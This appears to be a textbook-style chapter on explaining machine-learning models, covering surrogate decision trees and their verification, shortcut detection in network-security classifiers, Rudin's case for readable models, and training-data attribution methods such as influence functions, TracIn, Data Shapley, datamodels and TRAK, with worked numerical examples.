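In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) prioritize fidelity. Their networks control five simulated drones that exchange messages while capturing three targets on a grid. Trees fitted to the raw observations matched 78.2% of the networks' actions. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%, with a depth limit of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. Lowering the limit to 10 reduced fidelity to 91.2%, while raising it to 20 added only 0.4 percentage points and more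 than doubled the number of nodes.

Nobody can read 1,800 tests as an explanation, and Farooq and Iqbal intended the full trees for a computer. They translated them into a form that PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems, could analyse, and checked 18 properties:

- **Safety:** the trees met all five requirements. For example, the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%.
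- **Progress towards the goal:** they met five of six. They captured all the targets in time with a probability of 43.8%, short of the required 50%.
- **Cooperation:** they met six of seven, failing the requirement that drones take on different roles.

To check whether these results held for the original networks, the researchers ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them. The safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees', but the networks' probability of capturing all the targets was 48.2%, 4.4 points higher than the trees'.

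This simulation was necessary because 97.9% fidelity guarantees almost nothing about a long sequence of actions. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound:

probability of failure for the network ≤ probability for the tree + H × ε

Here *H* is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a rate of 0.021, the second term alone is 4.2, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1. The safety results transferred well because only 7% of the disagreements were in states close to a collision, while 68% were in crowded areas where the drones exchange many messages.

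The verification also has weaknesses. The researchers used PRISM to analyse pairs of drones and estimated the behaviour of the others from simulations. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in those estimates could raise the collision probability by up to 1.68 percentage points. They say the probability would still be well below the 1% limit, but the possible error alone is larger than that limit. The simulations of the networks are therefore the stronger evidence of safety. Unlike the simulations, the trees let an auditor trace the paths that lead to collisions, in extracts of 8 to 15 nodes.

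How much a tree's size matters depends on the task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The tree scored 488 to the network's 500 on balancing a pole, but 5,023 to the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They also found that some nodes the controller rarely visits are crucial to its performance, so methods that keep only the most-visited branches may remove nodes the controller needs. Their own pruning method reruns the controller and rejects a cut that lowers the reward too much.

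### Trees that change between runs

Repeating the extraction on the same model can produce a different tree, because the sampled inputs change. An error near the root has the largest effect, because if the first threshold moves slightly, every node below it receives different inputs, and the best tests at those nodes may change too.

In their 2017 work on model extraction, Bastani and colleagues measured how similar repeatedly extracted trees are, using a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. They extracted ten trees with their own method and ten with Breiman and Shang's. For each pair of trees from the same method, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold.

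| Samples | Bastani and colleagues | Breiman and Shang |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Ten times as many samples helped their method much more than the older one, but a third of the nodes still differed. The measure is strict. In the loan example, income and debt can tie as the first test, so one run may start with income and another with debt. These trees have no test in common at the same position, yet they make the same decision for every applicant. Vidal and Ferry note that comparing the leaves of two trees quickly shows whether they are equivalent, so an auditor can tell a harmless reordering from a real change.

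Jacobs and colleagues compared the trees' decisions instead of their nodes. They left out Trustee's final step, which picks the tree that agrees most with the others, and ran the rest 50 times on one model. Average agreement was usually high but fell to about 80% for a few trees. Someone who ran the procedure only once could have got one of these.

A more recent remedy, from Lu and Lee (2025) in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, works on one split at a time. At each important node, they draw a fresh sample about 100 times, find the best split each time and keep the most common one. In a simulation with nine such nodes, the best split used the same feature every time at eight nodes and 97% of the time at the ninth. They also prove that the chosen split converges as the samples grow, provided that there is a single best split and the sampling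 is uniform.

The loan model does not meet the first condition, though Lu and Lee consider exact ties rare and harmless. Uniform sampling is a bigger limitation. It becomes inefficient with many features, and they recommend it for fewer than 20 continuous features. It can also produce branches that no real case reaches, as happened when they imitated one model of Boston house prices. They advise readers to check what share of the observed data reaches each node.

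Repeating every split is slow, so Lu and Lee stabilize only the few nodes that people are meant to read and grow large ordinary subtrees below them. The fidelity or accuracy of the whole tree therefore doesn't apply to the short version made up of those few nodes.

Stability also doesn't determine which model to explain. Lu and Lee's trees for two models of the same house prices both gave weight to social status and the number of rooms, but one also gave weight to air pollution and the other to crime. Lu and Lee suggest choosing between the two according to a client's interests. This may be acceptable when exploring data, but a bank that has already refused someone a loan has to explain the model it used.

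### What Trustee found in published models

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to network-security models whose published results were excellent. Each tree suggested that the model relied on a shortcut, and they then checked this by testing the original model on altered or new data.

The clearest result came from a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's test decisions using only bytes 43, 47 and 49, which come from packet headers and have nothing to do with VPNs. The non-VPN recordings always included an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings didn't, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes.

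If the tree had described the network correctly, changing those three bytes to resemble non-VPN traffic would have made it misclassify every VPN sample. Instead, its accuracy didn't change. Only altering longer stretches had an effect:

| Altered bytes | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

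The tree correctly showed that the beginning of each recording revealed the answer, but it was wrong about which bytes the network needed. As in the homeowner problem, the tree had perfect fidelity to this published model on the test data but gave a false account of the features the model used.

In another case, a random forest detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing data in its memory. The unpruned surrogate tree had 899 nodes, but its top three branches were enough to raise suspicion about the model. The first test, on the size of the server's largest reply, identified every Heartbleed case. When the researchers removed that feature, a measure of the time between packets separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the original data had never closed the connection between messages.

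The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the forest detected none. This confirms that the forest had learned a quirk of the recordings. But the new attacks still had the large replies, so the tree's first test, unlike the forest, would presumably have detected them. Here too, the experiment supported the suspicion raised by the tree, but not the tree's exact rule.

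The third main case is nPrintML, which classifies traffic from individual bits of packet headers. Its surrogate tree relied on the time-to-live field, which limits how many steps a packet can travel. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so this field separated them. The researchers removed the most prominent bits and retrained the model several times. Even when only the bits for TCP options remained, its F1 score on the same dataset was 0.990, which suggests that the data contained many shortcuts.

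On traffic from a university campus, the original nPrintML model's average score fell from 0.999 to 0.282, and the model identified none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Another detection program supplied the attack labels, so some may be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Jacobs and colleagues caution that these cases don't represent the whole field, since they could examine only models with public code and data. They also stress that a tree that reveals no problems doesn't prove that the model is sound. In all three cases, the tree was most useful for identifying possible problems for an expert to check on the model itself.

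### Rudin's case for readable models

The failures above support Rudin's (2018) argument, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin reasons that an explanation matching a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation "must be wrong" somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell when to trust it.

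Rudin's more important objection is that even near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the fitted model could use race to approximate the scores of a tool that didn't have race as an input. Rudin would call such models summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

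A second model also gives people more to check. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and explaining the scores afterwards doesn't correct those errors.

Rudin's proposal would be costly if readable models predicted much less well. But Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful, structured features. The main example is a list of three rules, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, which predicts arrest within two years for:

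- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

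### Replies and evidence

Taken literally, "must be wrong" is too strong, because the compiled tree ensembles of the previous section match the original on every input. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) achieves the same for neural networks with categorical inputs. It finds the conditions under which each neuron is active and combines them layer by layer. In a small example, a network that judges tomatoes reduces to the rule that red tomatoes of medium or large size are ripe. Exact rules like these still fit Rudin's argument quite well, because people can use them in place of the network. For larger models, though, they can be too long to read.

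Someone who can query the model can sometimes tell when an approximate explanation is wrong by comparing the model's decision for the applicant in question with the tree's. This check does not show whether the tree reached the same decision for the wrong reason, so it does not answer Rudin's objection about features.

Some philosophers reply that useful explanations don't have to be completely true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that the natural sciences routinely use deliberate distortions, called idealizations, and tries to distinguish these from deceptive explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an approximation can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

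Whether a distortion is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. The homeowner tree is good enough to predict which of the current applicants the bank will approve, but it is unacceptable as the reason on a refusal notice or as evidence that the bank ignores income. These replies justify some uses of surrogate trees, but not the use that Rudin criticizes most strongly.

Another reply accepts much of the criticism but doubts that readable models are a good alternative. Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" but warn that readable models can involve a real loss of performance. Jacobs and colleagues consider readable replacements generally impractical for network traffic because the data are so complex. Their VPN case doesn't support this argument, since a tree with three tests matched the neural network on the published test data. A readable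 model trained on those data would probably have learned the same sort of shortcut, but an expert could have spotted it without a surrogate.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed, even for structured data. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, an ordinary tree was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the neural network on congressional votes, but 13.5 points less accurate on heart disease. Lu and Lee's comparison on Boston house prices produced a large gap as well:

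| Model | Mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 23.2 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 24.9 |
| Random forest | 10.9 |
| Tree distilled from the forest, including its large subtrees | 14.9 |

Rudin would object that ordinary trees and plain regressions are weak baselines. Greedy tree-growing software may use 200 conditions when five would be enough, whereas CORELS searches for the best rule list as a whole. Neither comparison included a readable model optimized that way, so we don't know from them how much accuracy one would lose. They do show that an organization can't assume ordinary decision-tree software will perform as well as the black box it replaces.

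Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains on images, but argues that designers can build some readability into them. The HalfCheetah result suggests that small trees also struggle with complex movement. The power-grid tree did better than the original network, but it was fitted to that network's actions, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have found it without the black box.

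Babic, Cohen and Savulescu ask what should happen when post-hoc explanations don't work and readable models don't scale to the task. In that situation, surrogate trees can still suggest faults to test, as Trustee's did, but evidence of those faults has to come from experiments on the model.

Rudin offers two possible rules for high-stakes decisions where a readable model might be good enough. The stricter rule would forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists, while the weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule is easier to defend on this evidence, because it requires people to measure the accuracy of readable models instead of assuming it. If the bank kept its scoring formula secret, it would break the stricter rule, because a tree that tests income and then debt makes exactly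 the same decisions.

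## Tracing an output to training examples

Training data attribution traces a model's outputs to its training examples, whereas feature attribution and surrogate trees describe the model after training. The usual standard for training data attribution is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in an output after removing one example and retraining.

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example takes one training run per example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a small image network that trains in 17 seconds, but retraining it once for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, would still take almost ten days on one processor. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the effect is also highly sensitive to randomness in training, so a single pair of runs may not be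 enough to measure it.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It calculates how quickly the model changes when an example's weight changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to removing the example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique into modern machine learning from robust statistics, where it had been used since the 1970s.

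Training minimizes the average loss over *n* examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and *zᵢ* for an example. Let θ̂ be the parameters at the minimum. The derivation has three steps.

1. Change the weight of one example *z* by a small amount ε. Training now minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.

2. Find Δ. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so 0 = ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ). For a small move, the gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus the curvature times Δ:

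   0 ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ

Here *H* is the Hessian of the average loss. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was the original minimum. The term ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ is negligible because ε and Δ are both small. Dropping both terms and solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

3. Find the change in the loss on a test case, which is approximately the test gradient times Δ.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. This gives

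change in test loss after removal ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the number is positive, the test loss rises without the example, so the example was helpful; if it is negative, the example was harmful. Koh and Liang's main formula has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to the example, not removing it. Sindlinger and colleagues mention this difference. Anyone using attribution software should check which convention it follows.

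Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. An example has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that barely raises the loss on the rest of the data.

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- Training has reached a minimum. Otherwise ∇R(θ̂) isn't zero, and part of the calculated movement would have happened anyway with more training.
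- The loss has second derivatives, since *H* consists of them.
- The loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so that *H* has an inverse.
- Removing the example is a small enough change for a straight-line extrapolation.

Neural networks usually violate the first and third, which is one reason to test the scores before relying on them.

### Three points and one slope

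A model with one parameter is small enough to retrain by hand. Suppose the model is y = ax, the training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the loss is the squared error. The best slope is

a = Σxy / Σx² = 23 / 14 = 1.643

Without (3, 6), the other two points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, so the slope falls by 0.643.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss at a point is −2x(y − ax), which is −6.43 for (3, 6). The Hessian is (2/3) Σx² = 9.33. The estimated change in the slope is therefore (1/3) × (−6.43) / 9.33 = −0.230, about a third of the real change.

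| Point removed | Actual change in slope | Influence estimate | Point's weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.049 | +0.046 | 7% |
| (2, 2) | +0.257 | +0.184 | 29% |
| (3, 6) | −0.643 | −0.230 | 64% |

The last column explains the errors. The fitted slope is a weighted average of each point's own slope, y/x, which is 1 for the first two points in the table and 2 for (3, 6). The weights are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. A point with more weight contributes more to the curvature, but the influence function uses the same curvature before and after the removal because step 2 dropped the term that would change it. With ε at −1/3, that term would have reduced the curvature from 9.33 to 3.33 when (3, 6) was removed. Dividing by 9.33 instead makes the estimate 2.8 times too small.

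For this model, the correction is exact:

actual change = influence estimate / (1 − h), where h = x² / Σx²

Statisticians call *h* the point's leverage. For (3, 6), the correction divides −0.230 by 5/14, giving −0.643. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) give a similar formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier, but found that this denominator had little effect on their estimates for neural networks. One example among tens of thousands rarely has much leverage. The correction matters more in small datasets and for unusual cases.

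The third step of the derivation adds its own error. For a test case with x = 2 and a correct answer of 4, the model predicts 3.29, so the squared loss is 0.51. Removing (1, 1) lowers this loss by 0.132, close to the influence estimate of a 0.131 fall. Removing (3, 6) raises the loss by 3.49, but the estimate is a rise of only 0.66. Even with the correct change in slope, the estimate would still be only 1.84, because the squared loss rises faster and faster as the prediction gets worse.

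### How Koh and Liang made it practical

A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Even Koh and Liang's model of handwritten digits, with 7,840 parameters, has a Hessian with 61 million entries. But the formula uses the inverse only to compute one vector, s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test), and software can multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without writing the matrix out.

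Koh and Liang describe two ways to find *s*. The conjugate gradient method treats the problem as a minimization and improves *s* step by step, but each step goes through the whole training set. A faster method uses one random training example per step. It starts with the test gradient *v* and repeats

s ← v + s − Hⱼ s

where *Hⱼ* is the Hessian for that example, scaled so that the curvature doesn't exceed 1. If the curvature were always 0.5 and *v* were 1, successive values would be 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct answer of 2. Once *s* is known, each training example takes one gradient and one multiplication.

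"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared its estimates with the results of actual retraining. The test used a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and one test digit that the model misclassified. The 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that digit were removed one at a time, and the model was retrained after each removal. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Estimates made by random sampling remained accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, a total of 50,000 steps, which is fewer than the number of training images.

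They also tested a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, adding a damping term to *H* to make the curvature positive in every direction. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. However, they retrained the network for 30,000 more steps from its existing parameters instead of from scratch, so this doesn't show that the estimates would match a newly trained network.

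The missing second derivatives were easier to handle. For a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, the influence estimates were much too large. Rounding off the corner only in the influence calculation raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining to 0.95.

Koh and Liang looked for mislabelled data using self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an example on the loss for that example. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then simulated a reviewer who checked the emails in order of self-influence and corrected any wrong labels. Checking in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random.

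In another test, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from its parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

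### TracIn

TracIn follows the loss on a test case during training and credits each change to the example that caused it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, first define an ideal version for a model that trains on one example at a time. An example's score is the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used it. The scores add up to the fall in test loss over the whole of training.

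For example, suppose training on the three points starts with a slope of 0, uses each point once and has a step size of 0.05. The test case is again x = 2 with a correct answer of 4, so its loss starts at 16.

| Point used | Slope after the step | Fall in test loss | Gradient estimate of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.100 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| (2, 2) | 0.460 | 4.95 | 5.47 |
| (3, 6) | 1.846 | 9.39 | 17.08 |

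The last column estimates the change in loss as the step size times the product of the training and test gradients. The estimate is accurate for small steps but not for the jump caused by (3, 6). Real training runs use much smaller steps. On a digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

The ideal version requires the test case to be known during training. The practical version instead uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

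TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z_test, θₖ)

where θₖ is a checkpoint and *ηₖ* is the step size at that stage. An example with a positive score is a proponent, because it reduces the test loss, and one with a negative score is an opponent. The cost is one gradient per training example per checkpoint, with no Hessian. Using only some of the steps may make the estimate less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the gradients are tiny after training has converged.

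In a test with 10% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points placed less than half of them there. All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the test doesn't compare their full versions. TracIn also did better on a smaller network trained on digits, where the researchers could include every layer, but the influence-function estimates were noisy and sometimes failed to converge.

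TracIn and the leave-one-out effect can disagree about whether an example helped. Removing (1, 1) from the full fit lowers the test loss, but the point has a positive TracIn score in the table because the slope starts far too low and every point raises it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the two methods differ because TracIn follows changes over time with a fixed training set, whereas leave-one-out compares different training sets.

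TracIn, which follows the training run, has an advantage over leave-one-out when the data contain duplicates. If (3, 6) appeared twice, removing one copy would lower the slope by only 0.14, while removing both would lower it by 0.78. Pruthi and colleagues point out that leave-one-out can therefore miss examples that have a large combined effect. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it.

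### Following the training run to its end

TracIn measures an example's immediate effect, but later steps can undo that effect. Leaving (1, 1) out of the run above makes the slope 0.1 lower after the first step. The step on (2, 2) then removes 40% of this difference, and the step on (3, 6) removes 90% of the rest, so the final slope is only 0.006 lower.

Unrolling methods include these later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study one called SGD-influence. For an example used at step *t* of a run with *T* steps, it estimates the effect of leaving the example out of that step as

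ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θ_T)ᵀ [ Π (I − ηₛHₛ) ] ∇L(z, θₜ)

The product has one factor for each later step *s*, showing how much of the difference remains after that step. In the three-point run, the factors are 0.6 and 0.1. The method doesn't assume that training has converged or that the loss is convex, but it requires a detailed record of the run.

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the results of retraining. For GPT-2, a small language model, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, it raised the correlation from 0.330 to 0.665. Its errors still grow with the learning rate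 and with the number of training steps that remain. On a small image network, its correlation fell from 0.791 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.090 at 0.001.

SOURCE and MAGIC are two other unrolling methods. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly stable within each, so it needs only a limited number of checkpoints. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates through the training run itself. Sindlinger and colleagues expect both to match the leave-one-out effect more closely than ordinary influence functions do, but left them out of their comparison because both methods scale poorly to many test cases.

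### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide a prediction among the training examples exactly, using only the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers *f*, and the last layer computes weighted sums of them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a penalty of λ times the squared size of the last layer's weights, and train that layer until its gradient is almost exactly zero.
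2. For each training example, compute αᵢ = −(1 / 2λn) × the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's output.
3. Score the example as αᵢ (fᵢ · f_test).

When the gradient is zero, the scores add up to the network's output before it is converted to probabilities. In the three-point example, a penalty with λ = 2 lowers the slope to 1.15, so the prediction at x = 2 becomes 2.3. The scores are −0.05 for (1, 1), −0.20 for (2, 2) and 2.55 for (3, 6), which add up to the prediction of 2.3.

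To explain an existing network, Yeh and colleagues fit the penalized layer to the network's outputs instead of the labels. On CIFAR-10, fitting the layer took about 7 seconds, and explaining each test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. In a collection of animal photographs, a network had mistaken 12 antelopes for deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. Each showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

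The penalty can change the model, as the slope of 1.15 shows, so the scores may not be faithful to the original model. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection and add that it is unclear how to trace influence through the earlier layers.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) apply Shapley values to training data in *What is your data worth?* The players are now the training examples, and the payoff is the performance of a model trained on a group of them.

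If a model with no data predicts 0, the three points together reduce the test loss from 16 to 0.51. Their Shapley values are 3.95 for (1, 1), 3.78 for (2, 2) and 7.76 for (3, 6). Removing (1, 1) from the full set improves the prediction, but its value is still positive because it greatly reduces the loss when it is the only point.

Exact values require a training run for every subset. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample permutations, as is done for features, but have to retrain the model after each addition. To save time, they stop partway through a permutation when performance is close to that of the full dataset and treat the remaining contributions as zero. This still takes many training runs, so the method suits small models or large blocks of data better than single examples in a large dataset.

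Data Shapley found mislabelled examples sooner than leave-one-out in tests on three models. On two of them, leave-one-out did about as well as random inspection. In a colon cancer prediction task using data from 22 British health centres, Data Shapley gave Nottingham's data a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham's data, patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. A negative value can therefore reflect an unusual population as well as bad records.

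### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts how a network would respond to one test case from a list of which training examples it trained on. Ilyas and colleagues build it like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output for the test case.
3. Fit a weighted sum to these outputs, with one 0-or-1 entry per training example.
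4. Use the weights as scores, and check the predictions on new subsets.

The fit includes a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. Without this penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks had a larger error than one fitted to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, which takes about a week on a machine with eight processors. The same networks can be used for every test image. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new subsets. The predicted effects of removing chosen groups of images had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual effects.

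For a fifth of the test images examined, the scores identified fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images whose removal was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. The best of the other methods tested would have had to remove more than 600.

A datamodel describes what a training procedure usually produces, so it averages out anything peculiar to a single trained model, such as the one a bank used to refuse a loan.

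### TRAK

TRAK estimates similar scores from far fewer training runs. Park and colleagues use five steps:

1. Approximate the network by a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters.
2. Multiply these gradients by a random matrix to shorten them, which approximately preserves the products between them.
3. Compute influence scores as if the result were a logistic regression.
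4. Combine the results from several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to zero.

For one network, the score of example *i* in step 3 is

φ(z_test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and *pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to the example's correct label. The matrix ΦᵀΦ plays the part of the Hessian, and it is small enough to invert.

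Park and colleagues tested TRAK's scores on image classifiers and a language model by using them to predict how the output would vary across networks trained on random halves of the data. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. It still needs several trained networks and a gradient for every training example in each one, so someone who has only the final model can't reproduce the full procedure.

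### Influential is not the same as similar

A common shortcut is to show the training examples that most resemble the test case, but these may not be the ones that most affect the test loss. In the three-point example, (2, 2) has the same *x* as the test case, but removing (3, 6) changes the test loss more than seven times as much as removing (2, 2).

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly recognized a picture of a fish. For a support vector machine, a training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from that picture, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For an Inception network, influence had much less to do with pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. A search for similar pictures would have returned the same list for both classifiers. Koh and Liang also found a handwritten 7 in the training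 data that made a model less likely to recognize another 7.

Training examples that resemble the test example are often influential. In the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, the largest weights usually belonged to training images that looked like the test image, which helped them find test images with near-copies in the training data. But a sensible-looking list of influential examples is weak evidence that a method works, since a plain similarity search would also produce one.

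### Why outliers head the lists

The influence formula includes the gradient of the training example's loss, which tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. In TRAK's formula, the factor 1 − pᵢ is 0.01 for an example whose correct label gets a probability of 99%, and 0.9 for one whose correct label gets 10%. All else being equal, the badly fitted example has 90 times the score. Such an example may be an outlier, mislabeled or hard to classify, and it can rank first among the influential examples for many unrelated test cases. The same happens with TracIn, and Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists to see a clearer pattern.

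Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, instead divide each score by the size of the example's effect on the whole model. One version is

relative influence = influence on the test case / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)‖

where the denominator measures how far the example moves the parameters. Suppose an outlier moves two parameters by 6 and 8, a typical example moves them by 3 and 0, and the test loss depends only on the first parameter. The raw scores are 6 and 3, so the outlier ranks first. The distances moved are 10 and 3, so the relative scores are 0.6 and 1, and the typical example ranks first.

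Barshan and colleagues listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With ordinary influence functions, the lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.511. With relative influence, the lists contained 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.928. Sindlinger and colleagues use a related normalization that scales the gradients to the same length, so only their directions matter.

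Normalized scores no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect. When Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked examples, removing those chosen by ordinary influence changed the model about ten times as much as removing those chosen by relative influence. A bank that wants to show an applicant the past loans most specific to their case should still use normalized scores, but shouldn't present them as measures of how much each loan changed the decision.

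## Finding influential examples for large language models

The influence formula combines the gradient of the output under study, the inverse curvature of the training loss and the gradient of a training example. In a language model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient has 8 billion entries and the full curvature matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The search is also slow because the corpus is so large. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimate that computing a gradient for every training sequence would take as much computation as pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. For the models of 2023, that meant spending millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat the expense for every output.

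A language model's answer may also contain hundreds of tokens, whereas a classifier gives a single label. As in feature attribution, the usual solution is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer given the prompt.

Pretraining normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a version of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues and add a damping term to it. The resulting score estimates how the finished model would change if someone nudged it towards one sequence while penalizing other changes to its outputs and parameters, rather than how retraining would change it.

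### Splitting the curvature into small matrices

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. It has 67 million weights, so its part of the curvature matrix has 67 million rows and columns, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) avoids building this matrix by making two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent of each other, and it treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. Since a weight's gradient at one token is an input multiplied by an output gradient, the layer's curvature *G* then splits in two:

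G ≈ A ⊗ S

Here *A* describes how the inputs vary together, and *S* describes how the output gradients vary together. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. *A* is 4,096 × 4,096 and *S* is 16,384 × 16,384, for a total of 285 million entries. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so software only has to invert these two smaller matrices, and only once per model. If *V* is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

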